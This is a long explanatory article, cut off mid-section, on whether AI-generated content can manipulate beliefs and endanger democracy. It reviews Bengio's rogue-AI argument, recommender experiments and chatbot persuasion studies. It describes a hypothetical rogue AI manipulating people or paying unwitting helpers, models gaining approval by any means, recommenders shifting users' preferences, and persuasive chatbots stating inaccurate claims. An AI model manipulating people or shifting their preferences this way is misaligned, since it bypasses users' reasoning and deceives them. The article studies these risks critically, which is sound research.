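# AI manipulation of emotions and beliefs through generated text, images, audio and video, and the threat to democracy

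## What is the claim, and what is needed to judge it?

Manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) means using software that can write, speak and make pictures to change what people feel, believe or do by getting around their judgement. Long before this software existed, people had similar worries about propaganda and television advertising, and later about social media. The worry took its present form in the spring of 2023, a few months after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and brought fluent machine-written text to a mass public.

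### The argument of May 2023

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, posted by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on his website in May 2023, describes how a rogue AI might come about, meaning an autonomous AI system that pursues goals harmful to people and outside their control. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems. The core of the post's argument about manipulation is three sentences long and follows a comparison with corporations, which society asks to make a profit within the law, but which sometimes find loopholes or lobby to change it. Bengio asks readers to imagine something like a corporation, but smarter and able to act without people. Such a system could exploit weaknesses in computer security. It may also soon manipulate people better than the "more primitive" systems behind social media, because AI systems already master language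 and generate credible text, images, sound and video. They might also learn from their interactions with people how best to influence emotions and beliefs. Bengio considers this a major danger for democracy and a way for a rogue AI to do great harm without a robotic body.

Bengio hedges the claim with "may", "might" and "could", and gives no evidence for it. He credits the point about language to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, first published in *The Economist* in April 2023, Harari argued that money, law, religion and human rights exist because people tell each other stories about them, so a machine with a command of language can influence them all. This is hard to test as a metaphor, but Harari also describes testable mechanisms. He argues that people who unknowingly debate abortion or climate change with a bot cannot change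 the bot's position, while the bot can hone its messages. A chatbot could also build what he calls fake intimacy and use it to shift votes or sell products. His only evidence on intimacy is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari then argues that democracy is a conversation, which people cannot properly hold if they cannot tell whether they are talking to a human being.

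Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) had already used the word "primitive" in March, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They wrote that the primitive AI of social media only curated what users made, and that even this was enough to polarise society and unravel democracy. Whether it did is an empirical question. If recommender systems (the software that chooses and orders what each user sees) changed opinion a lot, anything better at it is alarming, but if they changed it little, a new system could easily outperform them and still not matter much.

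Taken apart, the argument makes five claims, and different evidence bears on each:

1. Generated content is credible. People take it for the work of a person or the record of a real event, or give it the same weight.
2. It can influence people more than recommender systems did.
3. AI systems can learn from their interactions with people how to influence them.
4. This influence endangers democracy.
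5. It gives a rogue AI a route to serious harm without a body.

These claims depend on each other less than Bengio's paragraph suggests. A reader may know that a chatbot wrote an argument and still find it convincing, so influence does not depend on passing for human. Democracy could suffer even if no system ever learned to manipulate by itself, because a campaign or a foreign state can instruct one to. The claim about a rogue AI does not require a large average effect on the public, because a system that needs only a handful of helpers can fail with almost everyone it approaches and still find them. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written a month after the first post, Bengio points to people who are unusually suggestible and to criminals who would carry out a well-paid task without knowing that an AI was paying.

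### How the systems work

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Software first splits the text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every piece that might come next. During training, the computer compares those probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, about 15 trillion pieces for Meta's Llama 3. To write, the model picks a probable next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

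Nothing at this stage aims at persuasion, but the training text includes advertisements, sermons and novels whose characters lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes imitating such material as the simplest way a language model could acquire manipulative behaviour.

Developers then continue with post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. They can train it further on examples of good conversations, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Human judges are too slow and expensive to score millions of replies, so developers usually collect a smaller number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. If r(x, y) is the score that the reward model predicts for reply y in conversation x, training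 pushes the language model towards replies for which r is high on average. The procedure is the same whether r measures helpfulness, politeness, or success in changing someone's mind.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model of that last kind. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot argued for a political position and participants stated their opinion before and after. The model learned to predict, at each turn, how far a given reply would shift the participant's belief, so nobody had to specify which arguments work. In later conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted shift. The reward model only chose among replies, whereas reinforcement learning would change the chatbot itself.

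Rewarding a model for something harmless can also have bad results. Carroll and colleagues note that a model rewarded for human approval has an incentive to win it by any means available, and suggest this as a possible explanation of why language models sound authoritative even when they are mistaken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, attributes a growing share of recent improvements to post-training, the stage at which such incentives enter.

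Bengio's phrase about learning from interactions can mean two things. Within a conversation, a model adapts because the text it continues includes everything the user has said, but its internal numbers normally don't change. Across conversations, developers can use transcripts and ratings to train the next version. This second kind of learning could build up a lasting skill at influencing people.

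Image, voice and video generators work on a related principle. To build many image generators, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a model to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until it has a picture that fits a written description. Video generators do this for whole sequences of frames. Voice generators turn text into speech, and some can match a particular speaker from a short recording. Older editing tools altered existing recordings. Each item required suitable source material and a skilled person's time, and an investigator could sometimes find the original and compare the two. A generator needs a sentence or a sample, makes the hundredth version as easily as the first, and may leave no original to find. Either kind of tool can produce a deepfake, which is a realistic image, recording or video of a person doing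 or saying something they did not.

### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest term the argument needs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines it as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and distinguishes its forms by how they affect that person's reasoning.

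Suppose that a town will vote on a tax for flood defences and that a chatbot has instructions to win support for it. Showing a resident a dramatic photograph of the last flood is a form of persuasion that adds little information, but few people would object to it. Laying out the flood maps, the cost per household and the sources for both is rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the resident examines it. If the chatbot has inferred that she lies awake worrying about her elderly father, and it brings up his drowning whenever she raises a doubt, that is manipulation, because it bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason. Inventing an engineer's report would be deception, which deliberately causes a false belief. Akbulut et al. and Carroll et al. both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Threatening to publish her medical history unless she votes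 yes would be coercion, which leaves her reasoning intact and relies on it, since she correctly works out that only one acceptable option remains.

Real cases are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts and evidence, which sounds like rational persuasion, but about a fifth of their checkable claims were inaccurate.

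Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation: process harm, when someone's reasoning has been bypassed, whatever follows, and outcome harm, when the person ends up worse off. A chatbot that exploits a smoker's anxieties to frighten him into quitting causes process harm but no outcome harm, while an honest adviser whose sound advice loses a client money causes only outcome harm. The law tends to focus on outcomes. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That seems too narrow for democracy, because voters manipulated into supporting a good policy have still not decided the matter for themselves.

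The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and recorded changes in belief and behaviour, as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict their success. A model may therefore use many manipulative cues with little effect, or affect people without using any obvious ones.

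Another question is whether manipulation requires intent. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition, and most philosophers who work on the subject require the manipulator to have some intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a hypothetical case that challenges this requirement. An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos of interest and measures interest by viewing time. After some training, the algorithm shows everyone propaganda for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and frightened opponents keep watching. The engineer did not intend this and the algorithm has no intentions, yet it is natural to say that viewers were manipulated.

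But dropping the requirement of intention makes the definition too broad. The same piece describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reason, but has plainly not manipulated him. The proposed fix is to require that the behaviour exist partly because it tends to have this kind of influence. The algorithm shows propaganda because it keeps people watching, whereas the stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel.

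Carroll and colleagues keep the notion of intent but define it without reference to an inner life. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from a one-off accident, but they concede that nobody agrees on how to measure it. The Cardiff condition looks more useful for Bengio's argument. A system that learns which replies move people will keep those replies because they move people, even if no one at the company wanted that. Researchers could also test the condition by changing what the training rewards and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

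### What a persuasive effect measures

Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from one experimental design. Researchers recruit people online and ask how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign each person at random either to a treatment group, which talks to the chatbot or reads the message, or to a control group, which does not. Afterwards everyone answers again. The persuasive effect is the average answer in the treatment group minus the average answer in the control group:

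effect = 58 − 50 = 8 points

The control group is needed because opinions can change without any persuasion. If both groups started at 47, the treatment group rose by 11 points and the control group by 3, so only the remaining 8 points can be attributed to the chatbot. That estimate is also affected by chance. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 25 points), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 11, so a rival chatbot that scored 7 in a study of the same size would not be clearly less persuasive.

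It also helps to check what the control group did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side. If a chatbot moved people from 50 to 58, and such cards alone would have moved them to 55, its measured effect would be 3 points instead of 8, though it would be just as persuasive.

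An average shift of eight points in agreement could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in five moved by 40 points and the rest did not move, so it cannot be read as eight per cent of the vote. Someone who goes from 20 to 28 still opposes the policy, while someone who goes from 46 to 54 has changed sides. A change of opinion also does not reliably lead to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

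The figure is also usually measured minutes after the conversation, and the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers followed up with participants after five to ten months. If the imaginary 8 points faded at those rates, about 3 would remain after a month and little more than 1 after five to ten months. We can't tell from a single session whether repeated conversations would renew the effect.

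The people in these studies were also paid to take part. Half the persuasive conversations in the first 2026 experiment lasted 14 minutes or longer, and both sets of researchers doubt that many people would discuss public policy with a machine for that long unpaid. Outside a survey, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how well it persuades each of them. This may partly explain why the report that Bengio chairs finds little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, even though it accepts that such content changes beliefs in experiments, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

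## How did recommender systems influence people, and what changes when the system makes the content?

Recommender systems don't write content, so any influence they have comes from choosing what to show people and in what order. Harari, Harris and Raskin believed this was enough to polarise society. Their claim is easier to judge now than in the spring of 2023, because researchers have since published more experiments on real feeds. The results also provide a baseline for judging what generated content might add.

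### How a feed gets its order

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) divides the work behind a social media feed into four stages. Software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. Next it scores each one, and finally it adjusts the order, for example to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

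The score depends on predictions about what the user will do with a post. The software makes them from records of how similar people reacted to similar posts, and the user's own past behaviour counts for most. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. A shortened version of a sample formula that Brown gives looks like this:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) − 7 × P(low-quality news)

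P(like) is the probability that this user will like this post, P(low-quality news) is the probability that the post is low-quality news, and so on. Brown's longer formula also adds a term for expected viewing time and subtracts terms for fake accounts and clickbait.

Take the resident whose town is about to vote on a flood-defence tax, and suppose that three posts are competing for the top of her feed. With invented probabilities, the sum might come out as follows:

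| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | P(low-quality news) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.65 |
| The council's breakdown of the costs | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.36 |
| An angry post calling the tax's supporters liars | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The angry post ranks first because one share counts as much as ten likes, even though she is less than half as likely to like it as she is to like the photograph. Nobody at the platform chose to favour anger, and the formula has no term for it. If the software estimated the chance that the post was low-quality news at 0.20 instead of 0.05, the post's value would fall to zero and it would rank last. Brown points out that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, so how much a feed favours such posts depends heavily on weights that outsiders seldom see.

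Ranking also changes what people write. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Such a change affects every reader, including those who never use a ranked feed.

### Could a feed change what people want?

The software in this example looks for a post that suits the resident's existing preferences. Some researchers worry about systems that would perform better by changing those preferences.

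In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that software built to maximise clicks can either show people what they like to click on or alter their preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he argues, so the software can get more clicks by making people more extreme. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a related argument in a Twitter thread of March 2018, which Morlock Elloi (2018) copied to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience*. Chollet wrote that Facebook can both measure what people do and control what they see, so it can keep adjusting the feed until the opinions and behaviour it wants appear. In Chollet's account somebody chooses those opinions, whereas in Russell's the shift can happen without anyone choosing it, as a by-product of the search for clicks.

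A recommender's influence depends heavily on how far ahead it optimises. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues observe that no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. For instance, it might steer people into a long series of videos that they keep watching because they have already spent hours on it.

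*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of how a recommender system could change users' preferences. The simulation represented each user's preferences and each item of content as a direction, like a compass needle, and engagement was high when the two lined up. The simulated users all started with similar preferences and gradually moved towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. When their preferences pointed in certain directions, their choices were less random, which made them easier to please.

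One recommender in the simulation aimed for immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence of ten choices. The long-term recommender earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, but it also moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. When the researchers scored the same content by users' original preferences, the short-term recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one scored −0.08. The long-term recommender's users had ended up enjoying content that would have been worthless to them at the start. The researchers then changed the training to also reward content that suited users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score by original preferences rose to 6.21.

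The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less, so a system does not have to plan ahead to change people. But the users were simulated, and the researchers chose conditions in which a system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that a real system may have this incentive and never act on it, because it has too little data, training or capacity to learn how to shift preferences.

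A real feed full of extreme posts would not confirm Russell's mechanism either, because software with no long-term objective will also select extreme posts if they attract clicks today. Better evidence would be a system that passes up clicks now to make its users more predictable later. None of the field experiments described below tested for that. They tested the more basic question of whether people change when their feeds do.

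### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week, some users saw fewer positive posts than usual and others saw fewer negative ones. The first group used more negative words in their own updates, and the second used more positive words. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through the network without people noticing.

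The researchers measured vocabulary, though, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. With almost 690,000 participants, even a tiny average difference is statistically detectable. Chollet's thread cites Facebook experiments from this period as proof that the company could control its users' moods, but a change in average word use can't show nearly that much. The experiment did show that a platform can alter what hundreds of thousands of people see in order to study their emotions. Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the freedom to opt out.

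Later experiments tested effects on political opinion. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments on like-minded content and political news on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes. Taken alone, these results would suggest that feed algorithms have little influence on politics.

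For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), which in 2023 let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 had been using the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

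Switching it on moved people in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who moved to the ranked feed were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

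A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a shift of 3 points. Switching the algorithm off produced no comparable shift back, and a small sample does not explain this, because that group was three times as large. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

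A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear, and posts by news organisations were 58% less likely.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain why the effect went only one way. Someone new to the ranked feed comes across conservative activists, likes what they post and follows them. If that person later switches to a chronological feed, the activists' posts still appear because the person still follows them. Among the participants whose accounts the researchers could examine, those who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists afterwards. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more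 posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Participants who left the ranked feed did not noticeably unfollow accounts.

This would reconcile the X result with Meta's. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. By then it might already have influenced whom they followed, and switching it off could not detect that influence. Experiments in which people quit Facebook fit this explanation, since quitting also cuts users off from the accounts they follow. Quitting in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and quitting before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, though the second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

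The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The minority who had chosen X's chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated than the others, and perhaps keener to control what they saw. Adjusting for measured characteristics did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences could account for part of the asymmetry. The effect also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unmoved. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook, which has a different algorithm and owner, by switching on the ranked feed for people who have not been using it.

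Comparing a whole algorithm with no algorithm mixes many changes together, since X's ranking also promotes entertainment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, isolated the effect of one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down some people's feeds and adding extra ones to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

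People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by 2.5 points. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points, and less sadness, by about 4, while those who saw more reported increases of about the same size. Neither difference appeared in the final survey, so these emotions probably passed quickly. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

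Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the change sound more lasting than the evidence allows, because they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended and did not test whether it persisted. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the common claim that anger attracts clicks. In the town with the flood tax, the angry post might rank first as much because of its subject as its tone.

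These experiments show real effects of a few points, far short of the unravelling of democracy. They cannot rule out larger effects that build up over years or reach everyone at once, because each compares individual users on a platform where everybody else carries on as before. If politicians have become ruder because ranking rewards rudeness, the treatment and control groups both read the ruder politicians, and the comparison misses the change.

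### What changes when the system can generate

A recommender can only show what someone has already made. If no post exists that would change the resident's mind about the flood tax, no ranking can produce one. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts to people's feeds, they had to collect them from other participants' feeds. A generator isn't limited to existing posts. In an essay quoted in Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You*, Chollet describes an algorithm that learns which content has shifted the views of people with a similar psychological profile, and suggests that it may eventually create the most effective content from scratch for one particular person.

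Every reader sees the same post, but a generated message could address the resident's street, her income and her doubt about the costs. A chatbot can also answer her objection, which a ranked post can't do.

Generation also makes it easier to find out what works. Posts written by people differ in dozens of ways, so a platform cannot easily tell why one does better than another. With a generator, it can produce twenty versions of a post that differ only in their opening line, show each to a few thousand people and keep the one that does best. Advertisers have long run such tests on a handful of versions. When a new version costs almost nothing to make, they can run the tests continuously and for much smaller groups.

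Mind Matters replies to Chollet that supermarkets already use lighting and confusing layouts to make people buy more, and that shoppers remain free to go elsewhere. People can also spend less time on a platform. But a supermarket's customers all see the same layout and can discuss it. If everyone receives a different message, a false or manipulative claim is harder for anyone else to notice and challenge.

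A generator can also introduce slants that nobody planned. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest warn that such harms can arise without malicious intent. Recommenders often guess a user's age or gender. A wrong guess in an ordinary feed leads to a badly chosen post, but in a generated feed it can influence the content itself, as can whatever stereotypes the model has picked up from its training text.

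### A recommender that makes its own videos

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has put much of this into practice for advertising. In *Recommendation as Generation*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Kuaishou, describe a system that infers people's interests from their behaviour and generates videos to match. The system runs on a platform with over 400 million daily users.

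The system first converts each existing video into a short series of codes. Half of the codes describe content, such as the products and topics that appear, and half describe style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. Each code can take one of 8,192 values. A model then uses a person's profile and viewing history to predict the codes of the video they are likely to want next, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text.

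An ordinary recommender would now look for an existing video that matches the codes. Kuaishou's system instead gives the codes and information about the product to a language model, which writes a plan with scenes, camera movements and pacing. Three AI agents, all the same language model with different instructions, carry out the plan. One arranges the pictures, another adds speech and music, and a third adds subtitles, effects and the appeal to buy. They can revise the video at most twice. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the system produces an advertisement to suit a woman between 25 and 34 who is interested in baby care, household goods and bargains.

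User feedback then goes into training. In simplified form, the system scores each candidate output like this:

reward = feedback − a × (shortfall in match) − b × (shortfall in quality)

Feedback combines observed behaviour, such as clicks, likes and purchases, with another model's predictions of engagement, because real purchases are rare and come late. Match measures how well the output fits the predicted interests, and quality covers picture, sound and effects. Match and quality affect the reward only when they fall below set thresholds, and the software adjusts the penalties a and b during training. Once an output clears both thresholds, only more feedback can increase the reward. No term measures whether the video is accurate or whether the viewer is better off for having bought the product.

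The system makes videos in advance and stores them under their codes, because predicting someone's interests takes about a tenth of a second but making a video takes about three minutes. When a user arrives, it shows a stored video with matching codes. If there is none, it shows the closest available video and queues the missing one to be made. Two people with the same predicted interests can see the same video, and viewers' reactions don't change a video while it plays.

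The financial gain was also modest. In a test on live traffic, the full system increased advertising revenue by 1.87% over a strong recommender that only chose among existing videos. Cheng and colleagues credit this gain to the generated videos, but in their own comparison the new codes alone raised revenue by 0.90% while the system was still choosing existing videos. That leaves a little under one percentage point for generation and the training that came with it. On a platform of this size, one per cent may be worth a great deal of money, but it does not suggest that viewers were unable to resist videos made for them.

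Revenue is also a very poor measure of belief. A parent who sees an advertisement for nappies may buy a different brand without changing her mind about anything important. To use the same system to influence political opinion, a company would need to replace clicks and purchases with a measure of opinion, which a feed does not naturally provide. Hackenburg and colleagues had to survey participants to get one. A chatbot's operator can collect opinions more easily, because people who argue with the chatbot tell it what they think.

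## How far does a conversation with a language model change minds, and why?

The reward model that picked persuasive replies came from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, which they believe is the largest investigation of AI persuasion so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced of their time. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute figures describe models that newer ones have surpassed.

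Participants rated three statements about an issue before and after the conversation, and explained their initial view in writing. Software chose at random which model they talked to, which strategy the model used and whether it received information about them. They could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The average effect across all these conditions was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. For comparison, seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved an index of political opinions by the equivalent of about 3 points. The two figures measure different things, because the chatbot argued about a single issue and the researchers asked about that issue straight away. Still, a few minutes of argument with a chatbot seem able to change one opinion more than weeks of using a ranked feed can.

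### Conversation, time and size

Talking to a chatbot changed opinions more than reading a 200-word persuasive message it had written. The difference was 2.9 points for GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues give as 41%, and 3.6 points, or 52%, for GPT-4.5. (They put the effect of GPT-4o's message at 6.1 points, which would make the first gain 48%.) But a chatbot can write far more than 200 words in seven turns, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of the extra material. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also points to interactivity as one possible reason why results vary so much between experiments.

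More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o lasted a month. In the 2026 experiments, a small part of the chatbots' effect lasted five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is unlikely to come from participants saying what they think the researchers want to hear, a standard objection to survey experiments. However, they had not registered the later follow-up in advance, and it covers only the participants who came back.

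To find out whether bigger models persuade better, the researchers compared 17 models without any special training in persuasion. They measured size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Starting from the 10.6 points that they took as typical of the most advanced models, the fitted line is:

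effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute ÷ compute of those models)

If the trend continues beyond the models tested, a model with ten times the compute would move opinions by about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times the compute by about 13.8.

Post-training could make a larger difference than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, and the gap was 3.5 points in a direct comparison. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be much larger, scored 10.5 and 9.1. They treat the two versions of GPT-4o as equal in size and attribute the gap to post-training. That is a reasonable assumption, but the true sizes are not public, and the compute figures for the commercial models are outside estimates. Among models post-trained by their developers, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

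If this is right, a developer could make a chatbot considerably more persuasive without using a larger model, and perhaps without meaning to, since nothing suggests that OpenAI revised GPT-4o for that purpose. A small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, was at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o when the persuasion reward model selected its replies.

### Does it help to know the user?

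Many fears about AI persuasion concern messages designed for one person. They owe much to Cambridge Analytica, a firm at the centre of widely publicised claims about the targeting of individual voters in the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways:

- They gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
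- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, including age, gender, education, ideology and party.
- They gave the same details to the reward model, so that it could choose replies to suit the person.

Without personalisation, the effect was 8.5 points. Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. In the town with the flood-defence tax, a chatbot given the resident's age, party and opinions would move her by 8.9 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a chatbot given no information about her.

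Even without a profile, the second chatbot could respond to what the resident says, such as an objection to the cost. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. A profile is also useful only if different people respond to different arguments. If the same flood maps convince nearly everyone, a chatbot gains little from having a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories that people respond to messages in broadly similar ways.

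Matz and colleagues took a much more favourable view of personalisation in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Their four studies, with 1,788 participants, covered subjects such as exercise, environmental protection and charitable donations. Messages personalised by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026).

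The two teams meant different things by personalisation. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT match the wording or content of each message to a psychological profile, such as a personality trait or a political ideology. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly gave the model facts about the person without specifying how to use them. The teams also used different measures. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matz and colleagues recorded how persuasive or effective people thought a message was, along with outcomes such as their willingness to pay or donate. People can admire an appeal that suits their personality without changing their minds, so personalisation could raise perceived persuasiveness a lot and agreement only a little. In their earlier paper on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that differing definitions may explain some of the conflict.

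In another widely cited result, GPT-4 with personal information about people had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human opponent without that information (Salvi et al., 2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). Because this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, it cannot show how much personalisation contributed.

Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no impersonal version of the same texts, so it does not measure what personalisation added, but it suggests that using a profile cannot make a weak message persuasive. The estimate of about half a point deserves more weight than the other results on how far AI can change political opinions, because it comes from a far larger sample and a direct measure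 of opinion.

This finding may not hold for a chatbot that has known someone for months. Hackenburg and colleagues had only the information participants entered in a survey just before the conversation. *Tailored to you* goes a little further. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third started afresh each day. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. Personalisation did make some difference to how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice.

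The chatbot in that trial was not used to persuade anyone of a political position, and the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 7.5 points, so a trial of this size could easily miss a gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Whether months of memory make a chatbot more persuasive about politics is still unknown.

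### Why facts, or claims that look like facts, persuade

In the 2025 experiments, the choice of strategy mattered much more than the profile. Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions. Suppose it has to argue for the flood-defence tax. If told to supply information, it would cite flood records and repair costs. If told to use storytelling, it might describe a family that lost its home. If told to use moral reframing, it would present the tax as an expression of values the resident already holds, such as loyalty to her neighbours. If told to use deep canvassing, a method campaigners use on doorsteps, it would ask about her views and listen before making any argument. A basic instruction just told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could.

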